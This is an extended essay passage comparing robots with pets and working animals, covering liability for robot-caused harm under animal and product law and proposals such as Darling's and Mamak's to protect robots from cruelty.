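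Kant's old dog could not be revived after its master shot it, but an owner can often repair a broken robot dog or, if its memory was copied, put the copy into a new body. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks robots should be "utterly replaceable", and that their owners should know that they neither suffer nor die. Danaher's suggested duty not to switch a robot off without good reason seems too strict, even for a robot that could feel, because switching it off overnight is more like making it sleep than killing it. Erasing its memory may be more serious, and ordinary rules about pets don't cover that.

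The philosopher Jaana Parviainen and Tuuli Turja, who researches social psychology and new technology, argue in *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?* (2021) that robots also lack motives of their own. They oppose researchers who class robots with pets as "companion species", the theorist Donna Haraway's term for beings that people live with and that shape them in return. They think that people value company partly because the other party wants to be there. A dog may come to its owner or walk away, be anxious when she leaves, or snap at a stranger. A robot wants nothing, and its owner can switch it on and off.

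Parviainen and Turja admit that pets are not completely free, since people breed, train and sometimes cage them. Owners may also think their pets are more willing than they are. But even a caged animal has preferences that its owner can frustrate, while a robot dog that turns away from its owner is only following its program. Parviainen and Turja want a separate category for machines that seem alive, rather than classing them as ordinary tools, partly because they worry that blurring the line between robots and animals does animals no good. They note that some robots have received honorary citizenship, while people still treat most animals as products.

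Engineers might one day narrow some of these differences. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies that must regulate and protect themselves, in the hope that something like feelings would follow. Sharkey doubts this could work, because a living body consists of cells that maintain themselves and each other, while a robot is assembled from parts made by other processes. If it did work, then to get a better machine, the makers would have created a being that could suffer. DeGrazia points out that people want robots to do dull and dangerous jobs, and that a sentient robot would have a legitimate complaint about doing them.

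### Which uses of the comparison the objection defeats

People owe it to dogs not to abuse them, because dogs can suffer. When a present robot appears to suffer, the best explanation is that somebody designed the display, so the comparison with animals does not show that people owe robots the same treatment. This objection does not rule out the argument for every future robot, since that would depend on evidence about how the particular machine worked.

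Robots' lack of sentience does not rule out using animals as a model for responsibility. The owner of a runaway horse has to pay for the damage because she was in charge of the horse, whether or not it can feel. Johnson and Verdicchio also reject this use, but mainly because people build robots and only train animals. Danaher points out in a post that a lack of feeling does make one difference. It would be cruel to make owners implant electrodes in their horses to stop them by remote control, but a law could require every robot to have an off switch.

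Robots' lack of evolved sentience does not undermine the use of animals to predict whether cruelty to robots will make people crueller to each other, because those who make this prediction, such as Darling, already accept that robots feel nothing.

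## Working animals as a model for responsibility and shared work

Darling's argument about jobs and accidents relies on working animals rather than pets. An ox is strong, moves by itself and sometimes does things its owner doesn't expect. Farmers found ways to share work with oxen, and lawmakers decided who should pay when one gored a passer-by. Darling thinks people can learn from both when dealing with robots, but the history of accidents is the more useful guide.

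### What oxen and pigeons could do

In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, Darling calls the horse-drawn carriage, in some ways, the original semi-autonomous vehicle. She compares the pigeons that carried mail and medicine with today's drones. In an interview for Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she discusses the psychologist B. F. Skinner's project to have pigeons guide missiles, which never went into service.

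These animals supplied abilities that people lacked, and people decided what to use them for. An ox can pull a plough for hours, but somebody has to steer it. A homing pigeon flies only towards its loft, so somebody first had to carry it to the place the message would be sent from. The honeyguide, which leads villagers to beehives, is a good example of complementary skills, but nobody owns or directs it. It doesn't help in working out responsibility, since nobody would have to answer for the bird if bees attacked a villager it had led to a hive.

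Darling finds similar divisions of labour among today's robots. A team in Perth coordinates and monitors the mining company Rio Tinto's driverless trucks, which run nearly a thousand miles away in Western Australia. Bomb-disposal robots let soldiers assess the situation from a distance. Darling also told Science Friday that Elon Musk tried to automate a Tesla factory, failed, and admitted on Twitter that he had underrated humans.

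### Who owns the ox

Working animals also replaced people. A farmer with a pair of oxen could plough land that would otherwise have needed many labourers with hoes. British mine owners used more ponies to haul coal after Parliament banned women, girls and young boys from working underground in 1842. Darling accepts that animals disrupted work, but denies that they replaced people one for one. Her claim holds for whole occupations, since farms still needed farmers, but animals could replace a labourer whose only job was digging.

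The same history supports a gloomier forecast if people are compared to the horses instead of the farmers. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries could do most of their work. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour might decline in the same way. People can vote, learn new trades and own machines, which horses could not, so his comparison may fail too. But the history of working animals does not support Darling's forecast any more than Leontief's.

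Darling told Kozlov that she would like people and robots to work together like a farmer and an ox. A farmer who owned his ox decided how to use it and kept the extra grain. A warehouse worker does not own the robot that brings shelves to her, and her employer decides whether it makes her job easier, speeds it up or eliminates it. She is more like a hired ploughman, or the labourer whom the ox put out of work. Darling acknowledges this problem, and told Science Friday that politicians and corporations make the choices about robots within an economic system that does not always serve the public.

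Darling's 2021 claim that robots could not completely take over anyone's job is already out of date for at least one occupation. In her book she describes Debbie, a driver near Baltimore who asked how long it would be before a robot replaced her. Companies in several American cities now run taxis without drivers. Staff help the cars remotely, much as the team in Perth does with the trucks, but this takes far fewer people than putting a driver in every car.

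### Who paid when an ox gored somebody

Modern law has two main ways of making a person pay for harm. Under *strict liability*, he must pay even if he took every reasonable precaution. Under *negligence*, he must pay only if he failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. Lawmakers have treated animals in both ways, and in some that fall between them:

| Law | When the owner answers for the harm |
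|---|---|
| Code of Hammurabi, Babylon, about 1750 BC | If officials had warned him that his ox gored people and he had neither covered its horns nor tied it up |
| Book of Exodus | If he had received a warning that his ox gored people and had not kept it in; the community stones the ox in any case |
| Roman law | Generally without fault, but he may hand over the animal instead of paying |
| English common law, wild animals such as tigers | Always |
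| English common law, domestic animals such as dogs | If he knew that this particular animal was vicious, or was negligent |
| German civil code | Always for a pet; for a domestic animal kept for work or income, he escapes if he took reasonable care |

The old English rules reflected how much danger the owner created. Someone who kept a tiger exposed his neighbours to an unusual risk for his own purposes, so he paid for any harm it did. Most dogs were harmless and many people kept them, so the victim of a dog's first bite often had no claim unless the owner had been careless. In 1971 Parliament replaced these rules in England and Wales with a statute that keeps much the same distinction. Many American states now make owners strictly liable for dog bites.

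German law makes an express exception for working animals that is gentler on their owners than the rule for pets. Legislators added it in 1908 to spare farmers and others who needed their animals to earn a living. A company that runs delivery robots might ask for similar treatment, but it can insure itself and add the cost to its prices more easily than a farmer with one horse could. So the useful work robots do is a weak reason to make the people they harm bear the cost.

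In Babylon, if an ox gored someone and its owner had received no warning, the owner paid nothing and the victim's family bore the loss. Darling's claim on Science Friday that people have always found ways to assign responsibility to the humans involved in such cases is therefore too strong. Still, the old laws show that an animal's ability to act on its own did not automatically excuse its owner.

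### Animals on trial

For several centuries, European courts also prosecuted animals. Darling described the practice to WIRED, which reports that officials gave a lawyer to a pig that had bitten a child and sent someone into the countryside to shout a summons to insects. Secular courts usually tried individual animals, while church courts dealt with pests that ate crops. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned a sow to death for killing a boy but spared her piglets because nobody could prove they had taken part.

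Darling thinks that lawyers who want to hold robots accountable risk repeating this mistake. The legal scholar Cofone (2018) discusses a European Parliament report which argued that "the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered simple tools". In 2017, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", but the Commission did not propose this. Cofone wrongly describes Parliament as having declared that a robot was an electronic person.

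Comparing electronic personhood to animal trials is a little unfair. Nobody planned to punish robots, and an electronic person would have resembled a company, with money set aside to pay victims. But a robot has only the money people give it. If its owner and maker provided too little, the victim would not be fully compensated, as could happen in Rome when an owner handed over a mule worth less than the compensation due for her injuries. Under present law, she could not sue the robot at all. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* explains that the law treats robots, like pets, as objects, and that people can sue only legal subjects such as humans and companies.

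### The owner as a negligent supervisor

In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed a framework called "Robots as Animals". They argued that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. John Danaher explains the reasoning on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, yet the law does not excuse him on that ground. Likewise, the people behind an autonomous robot should not be excused on the ground that even the best programmer cannot predict everything it will do.

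Kelley, Schaerer and two colleagues refined the framework in 2010 by distinguishing dangerous robots from safe ones. They suggested that lawmakers might ban or restrict dangerous robots, as some do with dangerous dogs. This is sensible because a robot mower with blades needs stricter rules than a robot seal.

A negligence rule works fairly well for horses because riders and farmers know how horses behave. They know that a loud noise may frighten one, and hold the reins accordingly. A shopkeeper who buys a robot may have no idea what confuses it, and cannot tell by looking at it that a software update has changed how it behaves. A court that asked only whether the shopkeeper had supervised the robot carefully would often have to excuse him.

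Even experts find it difficult to supervise a machine that nearly always works. The Robot Report describes how Uber decided in 2017 to put one safety driver instead of two in its self-driving test cars. Drivers were often alone for up to eight hours at a time, watching the road while the computer steered, and they commonly grew tired and stopped paying attention. In March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

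Darling warned on Science Friday about such arrangements, where a driver must watch the road constantly although the car does 99 per cent of the work. She would hold the manufacturer and the trainer responsible. Schaerer and colleagues' rule can also avoid the problem if courts apply it to the owner rather than to the nearest employee. A court could ask whether Uber, as the owner, was negligent in leaving one bored person in charge.

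### Johnson and Verdicchio: robots are products

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio agree that owners and makers should answer for the harm robots do, but they reject the comparison with animals as a way to reach this conclusion. They argue that an animal's owner trains a creature that already exists, while a manufacturer creates the robot. People fully understand how its circuits work, and programmers wrote its instructions. Even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it. In their view, strict liability and negligence apply to robots "simply because they are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability".

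An essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute raises a similar objection to the philosopher John Sullins, who compares a robot to a guide dog and thinks both can share moral responsibility with the people who train them. The essay argues that people make every part of a machine, but not of a dog.

Danaher answers Johnson and Verdicchio on Philosophical Disquisitions in three ways:

- *Training and making.* He doubts that there is an important difference between training a natural creature and building an artificial one. Engineers also start with materials and techniques that earlier generations left them, and breeders have altered domestic animals for centuries.
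- *Knowledge.* He denies that anybody knows completely how a robot works, since teams build robots from components that other people designed, and some software is too opaque for anyone to understand. He also doubts that knowledge alone makes someone responsible. Scientists have mapped the genes and nerve connections of the worm *C. elegans*, and are not responsible for what it does.
- *Control.* He points out that people could control animals much more closely if they did not mind being cruel. The neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain.

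The argument about the worm overlooks part of Johnson and Verdicchio's point. Nobody holds scientists responsible for a worm they only studied, but Johnson and Verdicchio are concerned with people who know about a machine because they made and sold it. Danaher is more convincing about the limits of that knowledge. He also defends the animal analogy as a tool in debate, since anyone who thinks a robot's autonomy excuses its maker has to explain why a horse's autonomy does not excuse its owner.

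### What makers know about a robot that learns

Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about programmers applies to an old factory arm, which repeats movements that somebody wrote down step by step, but not to a robot that recognises people with a learned model. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside such a model, using a huge number of examples, until its answers are mostly right. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian, and the engineers often cannot explain why the model mistook one for a bush. Even if they read every number in the model, they may be unable to predict its next mistake, just as a breeder could not predict whom a dog would bite by reading its whole genome.

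This refutes the argument from complete knowledge, but the makers are still in a very different position from a breeder. They choose the training examples, test the result, and decide how fast the robot may go and where it may travel. They can also change every robot they have sold by sending it new software, while a breeder who learns that his puppies have grown up aggressive cannot correct them overnight. This continuing control is a better reason for focusing on the maker than Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about circuits, and none of Danaher's replies refutes it.

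A robot's maker can also learn more from one accident than a dog's owner can. One terrier's bite is little evidence of how the terrier next door will behave, so liability under the old English rule depended on what the owner knew about his own animal. Robots with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so when one hits a child in a wheelchair, its maker has reason to suspect that the others could do the same.

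*Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, a law review article, proposes rules that suit this continuing relationship. Designers and operators would have to monitor their robots, build in emergency brakes, and keep supporting and patching the software. Courts would presume negligence if they failed to do so and apply the existing rules if they complied. Hammurabi's code also named precautions, covering the ox's horns or tying it up, so the court did not have to decide in general how careful an owner should be.

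### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Delivery robots have hurt people for decades. From the 1970s, office buildings used "mailmobiles", 600-pound machines that followed barcodes on the floor, and Darling reports that they often ran into people or pinned them against the wall. Suppose a café buys a modern robot to take meals to customers along the pavement. One wet evening, the robot's learned model classifies a woman crouching to tie her shoelace as a bag of rubbish that it can push past, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her wrist. Meanwhile, a café employee is watching six robots on a screen.

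#### Under the animal rule

If the court treats the robot as a domestic animal under the old English rule, the woman has to show that the café knew this robot was dangerous, or that somebody was careless. The café may have had no trouble with it before. Under Schaerer and colleagues' framework, she would argue that one employee could not properly supervise six robots. She would probably win if the employee had ignored an alarm while chatting to a customer, but would probably lose if the robot had struck her within half a second and given no alarm, because supervision could not have prevented it.

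If the court treats the robot like a tiger, the café has to pay no matter what precautions it took. This rule is simple, and the woman knows whom to sue. But it may seem harsh to apply it to a slow robot carrying sandwiches, and the café did not design the system that failed. The café would have to try to recover the money from the company that did.

#### Under product liability

The woman can also claim against the manufacturer. In the European Union, manufacturers have been strictly liable for defective products since a 1985 directive. She does not have to show that anybody was careless, but she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

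It may be unclear who the manufacturer is. Axios' *A brave new world* quotes John Kingston, who studies AI and law, on a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. The manufacturer might be the car company, a subcontractor that wrote the software or the supplier of a faulty camera. The café's robot could involve as many companies.

The EU revised its directive in 2024. The new version applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot already on the pavement in October 2026 stays under the old rules. The revision changes the woman's claim in several ways:

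- Software, including an AI system, counts as a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive.
- Courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning when they decide whether it is defective.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates, or from missing safety updates, if these were within its control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely.
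- The makers of defective components, including software, are liable along with the maker of the whole robot.

These changes matter because the woman has no access to the model or its training data. She would still have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a robot to recognise a crouching adult in the rain. Most judges would probably agree, but her case would be harder to make if the accident were more unusual. Unless national law removes this defence, the manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

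American law varies by state. Sellers are generally strictly liable for defective products, but many states require an injured person who blames the design to show that a reasonable, safer alternative was available. Someone with a broken wrist would probably need an expert to prove this about a learned model, and the expert might cost more than the claim is worth.

#### When nobody saw it coming

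In the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Four Questions Ryan Calo*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that a court can treat a crashed driverless car as a defective product. He worries more about robots that cause harm nobody intended or foresaw, because there may be a victim but no perpetrator. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

Cofone would accept part of this gap. *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) discusses his view of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. He thinks Microsoft's liability should depend on how far it could have foreseen this. He grants that strict liability would encourage the most caution, but prefers a foreseeability test because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, rarely holds people responsible for what they cannot foresee.

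Animal law offers an answer to him. A man who keeps a tiger cannot foresee whom it will maul or when, but he can foresee that it might maul somebody, and the law makes him pay for creating that risk. The robot's maker could not have predicted that the robot would mistake this woman for a bag, but it knew that learned models sometimes misclassify people. If foreseeability means foreseeing the particular mistake, Cofone's test leaves the woman to bear the loss from a risk that she did not choose and the maker profits from. If it means foreseeing that some mistakes will happen, nearly every maker of such robots meets the test, which then comes close to strict liability.

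The woman can rely on both the animal rule and the product rule, just as someone bitten by a dog whose lead has snapped can make a claim against both the dog's owner and the maker of the lead. *Liability for Robots*, a working paper in law and economics, proposes combining the rules by holding operators and victims responsible for their own negligence and making manufacturers pay for accidents in which neither was negligent. The café would pay if its employee had ignored an alarm, the woman would bear some of the loss if she had jumped in front of the robot, and otherwise the maker would pay.

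The remaining problem is delay, because the café and several companies may argue for years about which of them was at fault while the woman cannot work. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 handles this better for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, possibly the manufacturer. A similar rule for pavement robots would make the operator's insurer pay first, as a horse owner's insurer does, and let it recover the cost from the maker when the product was at fault.

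## What animal-style rules for robots would look like

Some writers want rules for the harm people do to robots, in addition to liability rules for the harm robots do to people. Animal law is the obvious model, but societies protect pets, put working animals to use and slaughter livestock, so a rule to treat robots like animals would have to specify which animals.

### Which animals

Danaher's post on Philosophical Disquisitions mentions the sheepdog, which is both a family pet and a farm worker. The law can also treat one animal in very different ways. Kamil Mamak, a legal scholar who writes about robots, points out in *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022) that a court can convict a farmer of mistreating a cow that he could legally kill for meat.

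Darling expects people to sort robots just as unevenly. When Kozlov asked whether robots might share the fate of animals on factory farms, she said this was most likely. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay for the British animal charity RSPCA, she sees early signs of this sorting. More than 80 per cent of Roombas have names, and some owners who send theirs in for repair turn down a replacement because they want the old one back.

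When she told Kozlov that people might care more about a fluffy robot seal than about a living slug, she was accusing them of hypocrisy. People like to believe they care about suffering, she said, but their behaviour and laws show otherwise. In the essay she adds that people kill an estimated one trillion fish a year, and that campaigners have had very little success in getting the public to care how the fish are killed. A law based on how fond people are of something would protect the robot seal, which feels nothing, but not the slug, which may feel something.

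The rules for slaughtering livestock let people kill animals provided they avoid unnecessary suffering, so copying them would do nothing for a robot that cannot suffer. A pet owner's duties are also hard to copy, because hardly any of them make sense for a robot dog. Vet Help Direct, a British veterinary site, explains that under the Animal Welfare Act 2006 anyone responsible for an animal must take reasonable steps to meet five needs: a suitable environment, a suitable diet, the ability to behave normally, appropriate company, and protection from pain, injury and disease. Proposals for robots therefore tend to borrow only the ban on cruelty or the special laws for police dogs.

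### Property law alone

A stranger who deliberately damages somebody's robot already commits a crime and owes the owner compensation, whatever the robot looks like. According to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026), a New York Times report, roughly 5,000 delivery robots operate across the United States, mostly without incident. But despite these laws, people kicked, tipped over and beat them throughout 2026. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement, captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI", and drew nearly 2.5 million views.

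Police have made few arrests. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police said that officers don't know about an attack unless somebody reports it, which the robot can't do. Ali Kashani, who runs the delivery company Serve Robotics, said that his company very rarely calls the police and would rather not take up their time. So property law is weak here mostly because it is rarely enforced, and a new offence of cruelty to robots would have the same problem.

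Property law leaves owners free to do as they like with their own robots, and it seldom covers rough treatment that causes no damage, such as shoving a robot that then gets up.

### An offence of cruelty to social robots

Darling's 2012 proposal would fill these gaps by making it an offence to abuse a social robot, whoever owns it. The offence would be difficult to define. A court can ask whether a beaten horse's suffering was necessary but can't apply that test to a robot, so a legislature would need a substitute, such as banning treatment that would be cruel if the robot were alive. Taking an AIBO apart to replace its battery would break that rule, so legislators would have to add exceptions for repair, testing and recycling, and probably for theatre and film.

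Mamak objects to the word "social" because a passer-by often cannot tell whether a robot has a social role, and might find out only after attacking it. Criminal law ought to let people know beforehand what it forbids, so he would base protection on a robot's appearance, which anyone can judge. Under his test, a highly sophisticated robot shaped like a stone or a loaf of bread would get no protection, because nobody is likely to pity it.

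### A ban on violence in public

Mamak's own proposal is narrower than Darling's in one way and broader in another. He would leave private violence alone, but in public he would protect all "life-like" robots, meaning those that resemble people or animals, whether or not they are social. He suggests roughly this wording: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." He avoids the question of moral status altogether and reasons from laws that already exist:

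1. Many legal systems forbid certain acts in public that people may do at home, such as swearing, drinking alcohol or going naked.
2. They do so because witnesses find these acts shameful or distressing.
3. Many people find violence against life-like robots distressing to watch, even when they know that the robots feel nothing.
4. So a consistent legal system would forbid that violence in public too.

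Mamak's examples come from Poland, where a person who commits an indecent act in public can be reprimanded, fined up to 1,500 zlotys (about 350 euros) or, in principle, detained. In 1992 the Polish Supreme Court described such an act as one that sharply contradicts accepted norms and causes widespread disgust, anger and indignation. For violence against robots, Mamak wants only a reprimand or a fine, with no criminal record. The rule would cover intentional violence but not accidents or artistic performances. In a book chapter that restates the idea, Mamak says the ban would exist for the sake of humans, not robots.

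He raises the objection that people also dislike seeing others spit or scream, which the law mostly permits. He answers that violence against robots is a new problem that will become more important as robots multiply. That is a reason to discuss the problem early, but it does not explain why this unpleasant sight deserves a fine when others do not. He also admits that researchers should find out what limits the public would accept. He cites a survey in which online users mostly opposed rights for robots but favoured protecting them from cruelty. Yang and colleagues' viewers also disagreed about legal protection.

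The third step was easier to believe when Mamak wrote. His evidence includes the dismay on Twitter after vandals destroyed hitchBOT, but the Sacramento men seem to have expected viewers to approve. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at LaSalle University, told the New York Times that such videos tap into fears about jobs and AI. She also asked college students whether they would kick a delivery robot for 100 dollars, and one in five said they would consider aggression. A norm of public morality needs broad agreement, and these reactions suggest there isn't any, at least among Americans.

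Some attacks are also a form of protest. Sparrow, in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), discusses a young woman who kicked a robot dog in the head. He thinks people should ask what such behaviour shows about them, but he makes a possible exception for police and military robots in public streets. He argues that, as governments use robots to watch and police people, some hostility towards robots may even be a sign of a healthy democracy. Mamak exempts art but does not mention protest, and a court would have to decide whether kicking a police robot at a demonstration was violence, expression or both.

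Appearance is also a less clear test than it sounds. Mamak opens with K5, a security robot that a drunk man knocked down and kicked in California in 2019. K5 is a tall, egg-shaped machine on wheels, so it is doubtful that his own rule would protect it. The robots that Americans attack most visibly are boxes on wheels, but Serve gives its boxes round white eyes and human names, and Kashani says the company had vandalism in mind when it designed them. If a legislature listed the features that count, such as a face or legs, manufacturers could win legal protection by adding eyes to a box.

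### Laws for police dogs

Police dogs have unusually strong protection for working animals. In 2016 a suspect in Hertfordshire stabbed a police dog called Finn, who survived. Vet Help Direct reports that prosecutors could charge the man only with criminal damage for Finn's injuries, because the dog was legally property. After a public campaign, Parliament passed "Finn's Law" in 2019, which stops people who attack service animals from claiming self-defence.

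American legislators have continued to strengthen such laws. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 61* (2025) changed the penalty for injuring or killing a police or fire animal. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, Idaho rules that apply from 1 July 2026 make hurting or killing a police dog a felony with up to five years in prison, and harassing one a misdemeanour. Offenders must also pay vet bills, replacement costs and the officer's lost time. *Bill Imposes Prison Time for Those Who Harm Law Enforcement Dogs* (Delamater, 2025) describes a federal bill that would allow up to 15 years in prison for attacking a federal police animal with a deadly weapon.

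Rules for robots could copy the parts of these laws that concern police work, since an attack on a police robot interferes with an operation and the police have to pay for repairs. But the law already punishes people who obstruct the police or damage their equipment, so these rules don't require a comparison with dogs. The long prison sentences for attacking police dogs depend on the dog's pain and on the loss to its handler, who has often trained and lived with it. Campaigners for Finn complained that the law treated a living creature as if he were a window, but it is accurate to treat a police robot as property.

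### Estrada's argument from the robot's job

Daniel Estrada, who teaches at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, also rejects the comparison with service animals, though he wants to protect service robots. He argues in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2017) that service animals can suffer and that they help people with disabilities reach places otherwise closed to them, whereas technology companies use delivery robots to serve their customers.

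Estrada starts instead from a remark by the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1947 asked for "fair play" for machines. Estrada takes this to mean that people should judge a machine by the standards they apply to a human doing the same task. A city deciding what a delivery robot may do on the pavement should therefore ask what it expects of anyone making deliveries there. His legal model is the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a lawyer does for a client. An agent's powers depend on the job and on how faithfully they can represent the person they work for. Estrada wrote soon after San Francisco had restricted delivery robots on its pavements. He thinks such robots need protection from bullying whether or not they qualify as persons.

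His approach works better for access to public space than for violence. It gives a city a sensible way to consider how fast a robot may travel and who must give way. But if somebody kicks a human courier, the main wrong is the injury to her, and she could object just as much on her day off. A robot's job doesn't give us that reason not to kick it. Any right the robot has to use the pavement mainly benefits the company that sent it.

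Pennsylvania has a rule like Estrada's. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that a 2020 state law classes delivery robots as pedestrians. Drivers must yield to them at crosswalks, and the robots must give way to pedestrians and cyclists. In October 2026 Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor of communications, blocked one and refused to move when the police told her to. She received a citation for disorderly conduct. She told CNN she had assumed she "had more rights than the robot did". She was protesting about jobs, privacy and the use of public space, which are all disputes between people. Estrada's framework makes this easy to miss because it starts with the standards a robot must meet in its job, while Marvin disputes whether robots should be doing that job on a pavement at all.

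### Limits on design

Johnson and Verdicchio's alternative, restricting the design of robots instead of people's behaviour, would be easier to enforce. A legislature could, for example, forbid consumer robots to yelp, cower or plead when somebody hits them. Only a few manufacturers would have to comply, and regulators could test robots before they went on sale instead of monitoring owners at home.

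The rule would need exceptions for robots such as Simroid and Shelley, whose displays of pain or fear teach dental students and children. Some researchers would instead give robots more reactions. Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* that robots in social settings must be able to recognise abuse and respond to it. They worry that, because people see many robots as male or female, a robot that handles abuse badly could reinforce violence against women. A careful rule could satisfy both sides, because a robot can object without pretending to be in pain, for instance by saying it will stop working.

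Design limits would not remove people's pity. Boston Dynamics' Spot does not cry out when an engineer kicks it, but it staggers and recovers, which it must do to stay upright. In Darling's experiment, people hesitated with the mallet because of a story about the toy, not a feature of it. The limits would also do nothing for delivery robots, which people attack even without yelping to provoke them.

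### Informal norms for owners

Most of what people expect of a good pet owner is not required by law, and a society could have similar expectations about robots. In *How Should We Treat Pet Robots?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a demanding set. Owners should treat pet robots as partners or family members, keep them charged and their software up to date, and not abuse them or throw them away. They should also not value the robots above people. To illustrate this last point, Li and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar about a woman named Karen, who has lived with a robot dinosaur for years. When a car speeds towards the dinosaur and a child playing with it, Karen saves the dinosaur. Li and colleagues say that she should have saved the child.

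Their other norms mix good advice with care that only a living pet could need. Updating a robot's software protects people in the house from faults and hackers. But unlike an abandoned dog, which may starve, a robot left in a cupboard is no worse off. Li and colleagues say that an owner can "revive" a destroyed robot by copying its memory into another of the same model, which weakens their objection to discarding one. They also advise owners to leave robots alone at times so that the robots learn to cope with loneliness, but do not show that a robot can be lonely.

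They credit Johnson for their claim that cruelty to robots makes people crueller, but the abstract of Johnson and Verdicchio's paper calls the animal analogy misleading on that question. This leaves the proposed norms with little support beyond the general appeal of kindness.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests a milder attitude in UW Medicine's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*. She compares it to the way people relate to a majestic mountain or a starry sky, and points to Shinto, in which spirits inhabit objects as well as living things. This appreciation discourages pointless destruction, as Kant's remark about crystals does, without inventing needs for the machine, and it leaves people free to switch their robots off.

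### Bills in 2026

No legislature appears to have made cruelty to robots an offence. Recent bills are mostly meant to protect people. A 2026 Massachusetts bill would ban the sale and use of robots with weapons, and the use of robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain anyone, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a similar proposal in New York. WSB-TV's *New bill may put regulations on food delivery robots in Atlanta* (2026) reports that a Georgia bill would limit delivery robots to 7 miles an hour on pavements and require them to make a sound.

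The closest thing to a robot-protection bill is the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1233* (2026). As filed, it would penalize damaging an autonomous vehicle or shooting at one, whether or not anybody is inside. The bill treats the vehicle as valuable property whose misuse is dangerous, regardless of how it looks.

Masís-Obando reports in *Why our brains treat AI like people and our laws don’t* that Utah banned legal personhood for inanimate objects, including AI systems, in 2024, and that other state legislatures are considering similar laws. He thinks a new category between person and thing may become necessary. A ban like Utah's would not seem to prevent an anti-cruelty law for robots, because such laws have protected dogs and horses for two centuries without making them persons.

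### The rules applied to four cases

| Rule | Owner beats a robot dog at home | Stranger wrecks a delivery robot | Suspect shoots a police robot | Engineer kicks a robot to test its balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property law alone | No offence | Criminal damage | Criminal damage | No offence |
| Cruelty to social robots | Offence | Offence only if the robot counts as social | Probably not covered | Needs an exception if the robot counts as social |
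| Mamak's ban | Not covered | Offence if in public and the robot counts as life-like | Offence if in public and the robot counts as life-like | Not covered in a laboratory |
| Police-dog law extended to robots | Not covered | Not covered | Offence with a heavier sentence | Not covered |
| Design limits | The robot doesn't yelp, but he may still hit it | No effect | No effect | The robot still staggers |
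| A real dog in England and Wales | Up to five years in prison | Cruelty and criminal damage | Cruelty, with no plea of self-defence | Needs a licence, which regulators would probably refuse |

#### The owner at home

Dogs and robots would be treated most differently in this case. The maximum sentence for animal cruelty in England and Wales rose from six months to five years in 2021, and the RSPCA and local authorities can step in before a neglected dog suffers badly. Only Darling's offence would restrain the robot's owner, based on the unproven claim that his habit endangers somebody else. Design limits would at least remove the yelp, the part of the experience that might harm him. If he smashes the robot to frighten his partner, domestic abuse law is the right law to use.

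#### The delivery robot

A person who beats a dog outside a restaurant wrongs both the dog and its owner, while a person who attacks a robot wrongs only the owner, and property law fully covers that wrong. Mamak's ban would add something when a kick leaves no damage, and for bystanders such as Jag Gonzalez, who set a toppled robot upright in Los Angeles and found the same one under attack three hours later. But a ban would not lead to more attackers being caught unless somebody reported them.

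#### The police robot

In March 2024 a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a Spot robot that the state police had sent in. The police said the robot might have kept an officer out of an exchange of gunfire, which is the purpose of sending one. If a legislature punished people for shooting a robot almost as severely as for shooting a police officer, a suspect would have less reason to fire at the machine instead of the person. Ordinary firearms law deals with the danger that gunfire poses to people nearby, whatever the target. A heavier sentence makes more sense for shooting a dog, because the dog is also a victim.

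#### The engineer

Britain has regulated experiments on animals since 1876. Today a researcher needs a licence for any procedure likely to cause a dog pain or distress, and regulators must weigh the harm against the expected benefit. Kicking a dog to see whether it stays on its feet would be very hard to justify. Engineers can run the same test on a robot because it feels nothing, and they need to run it to make walking robots safe around people.

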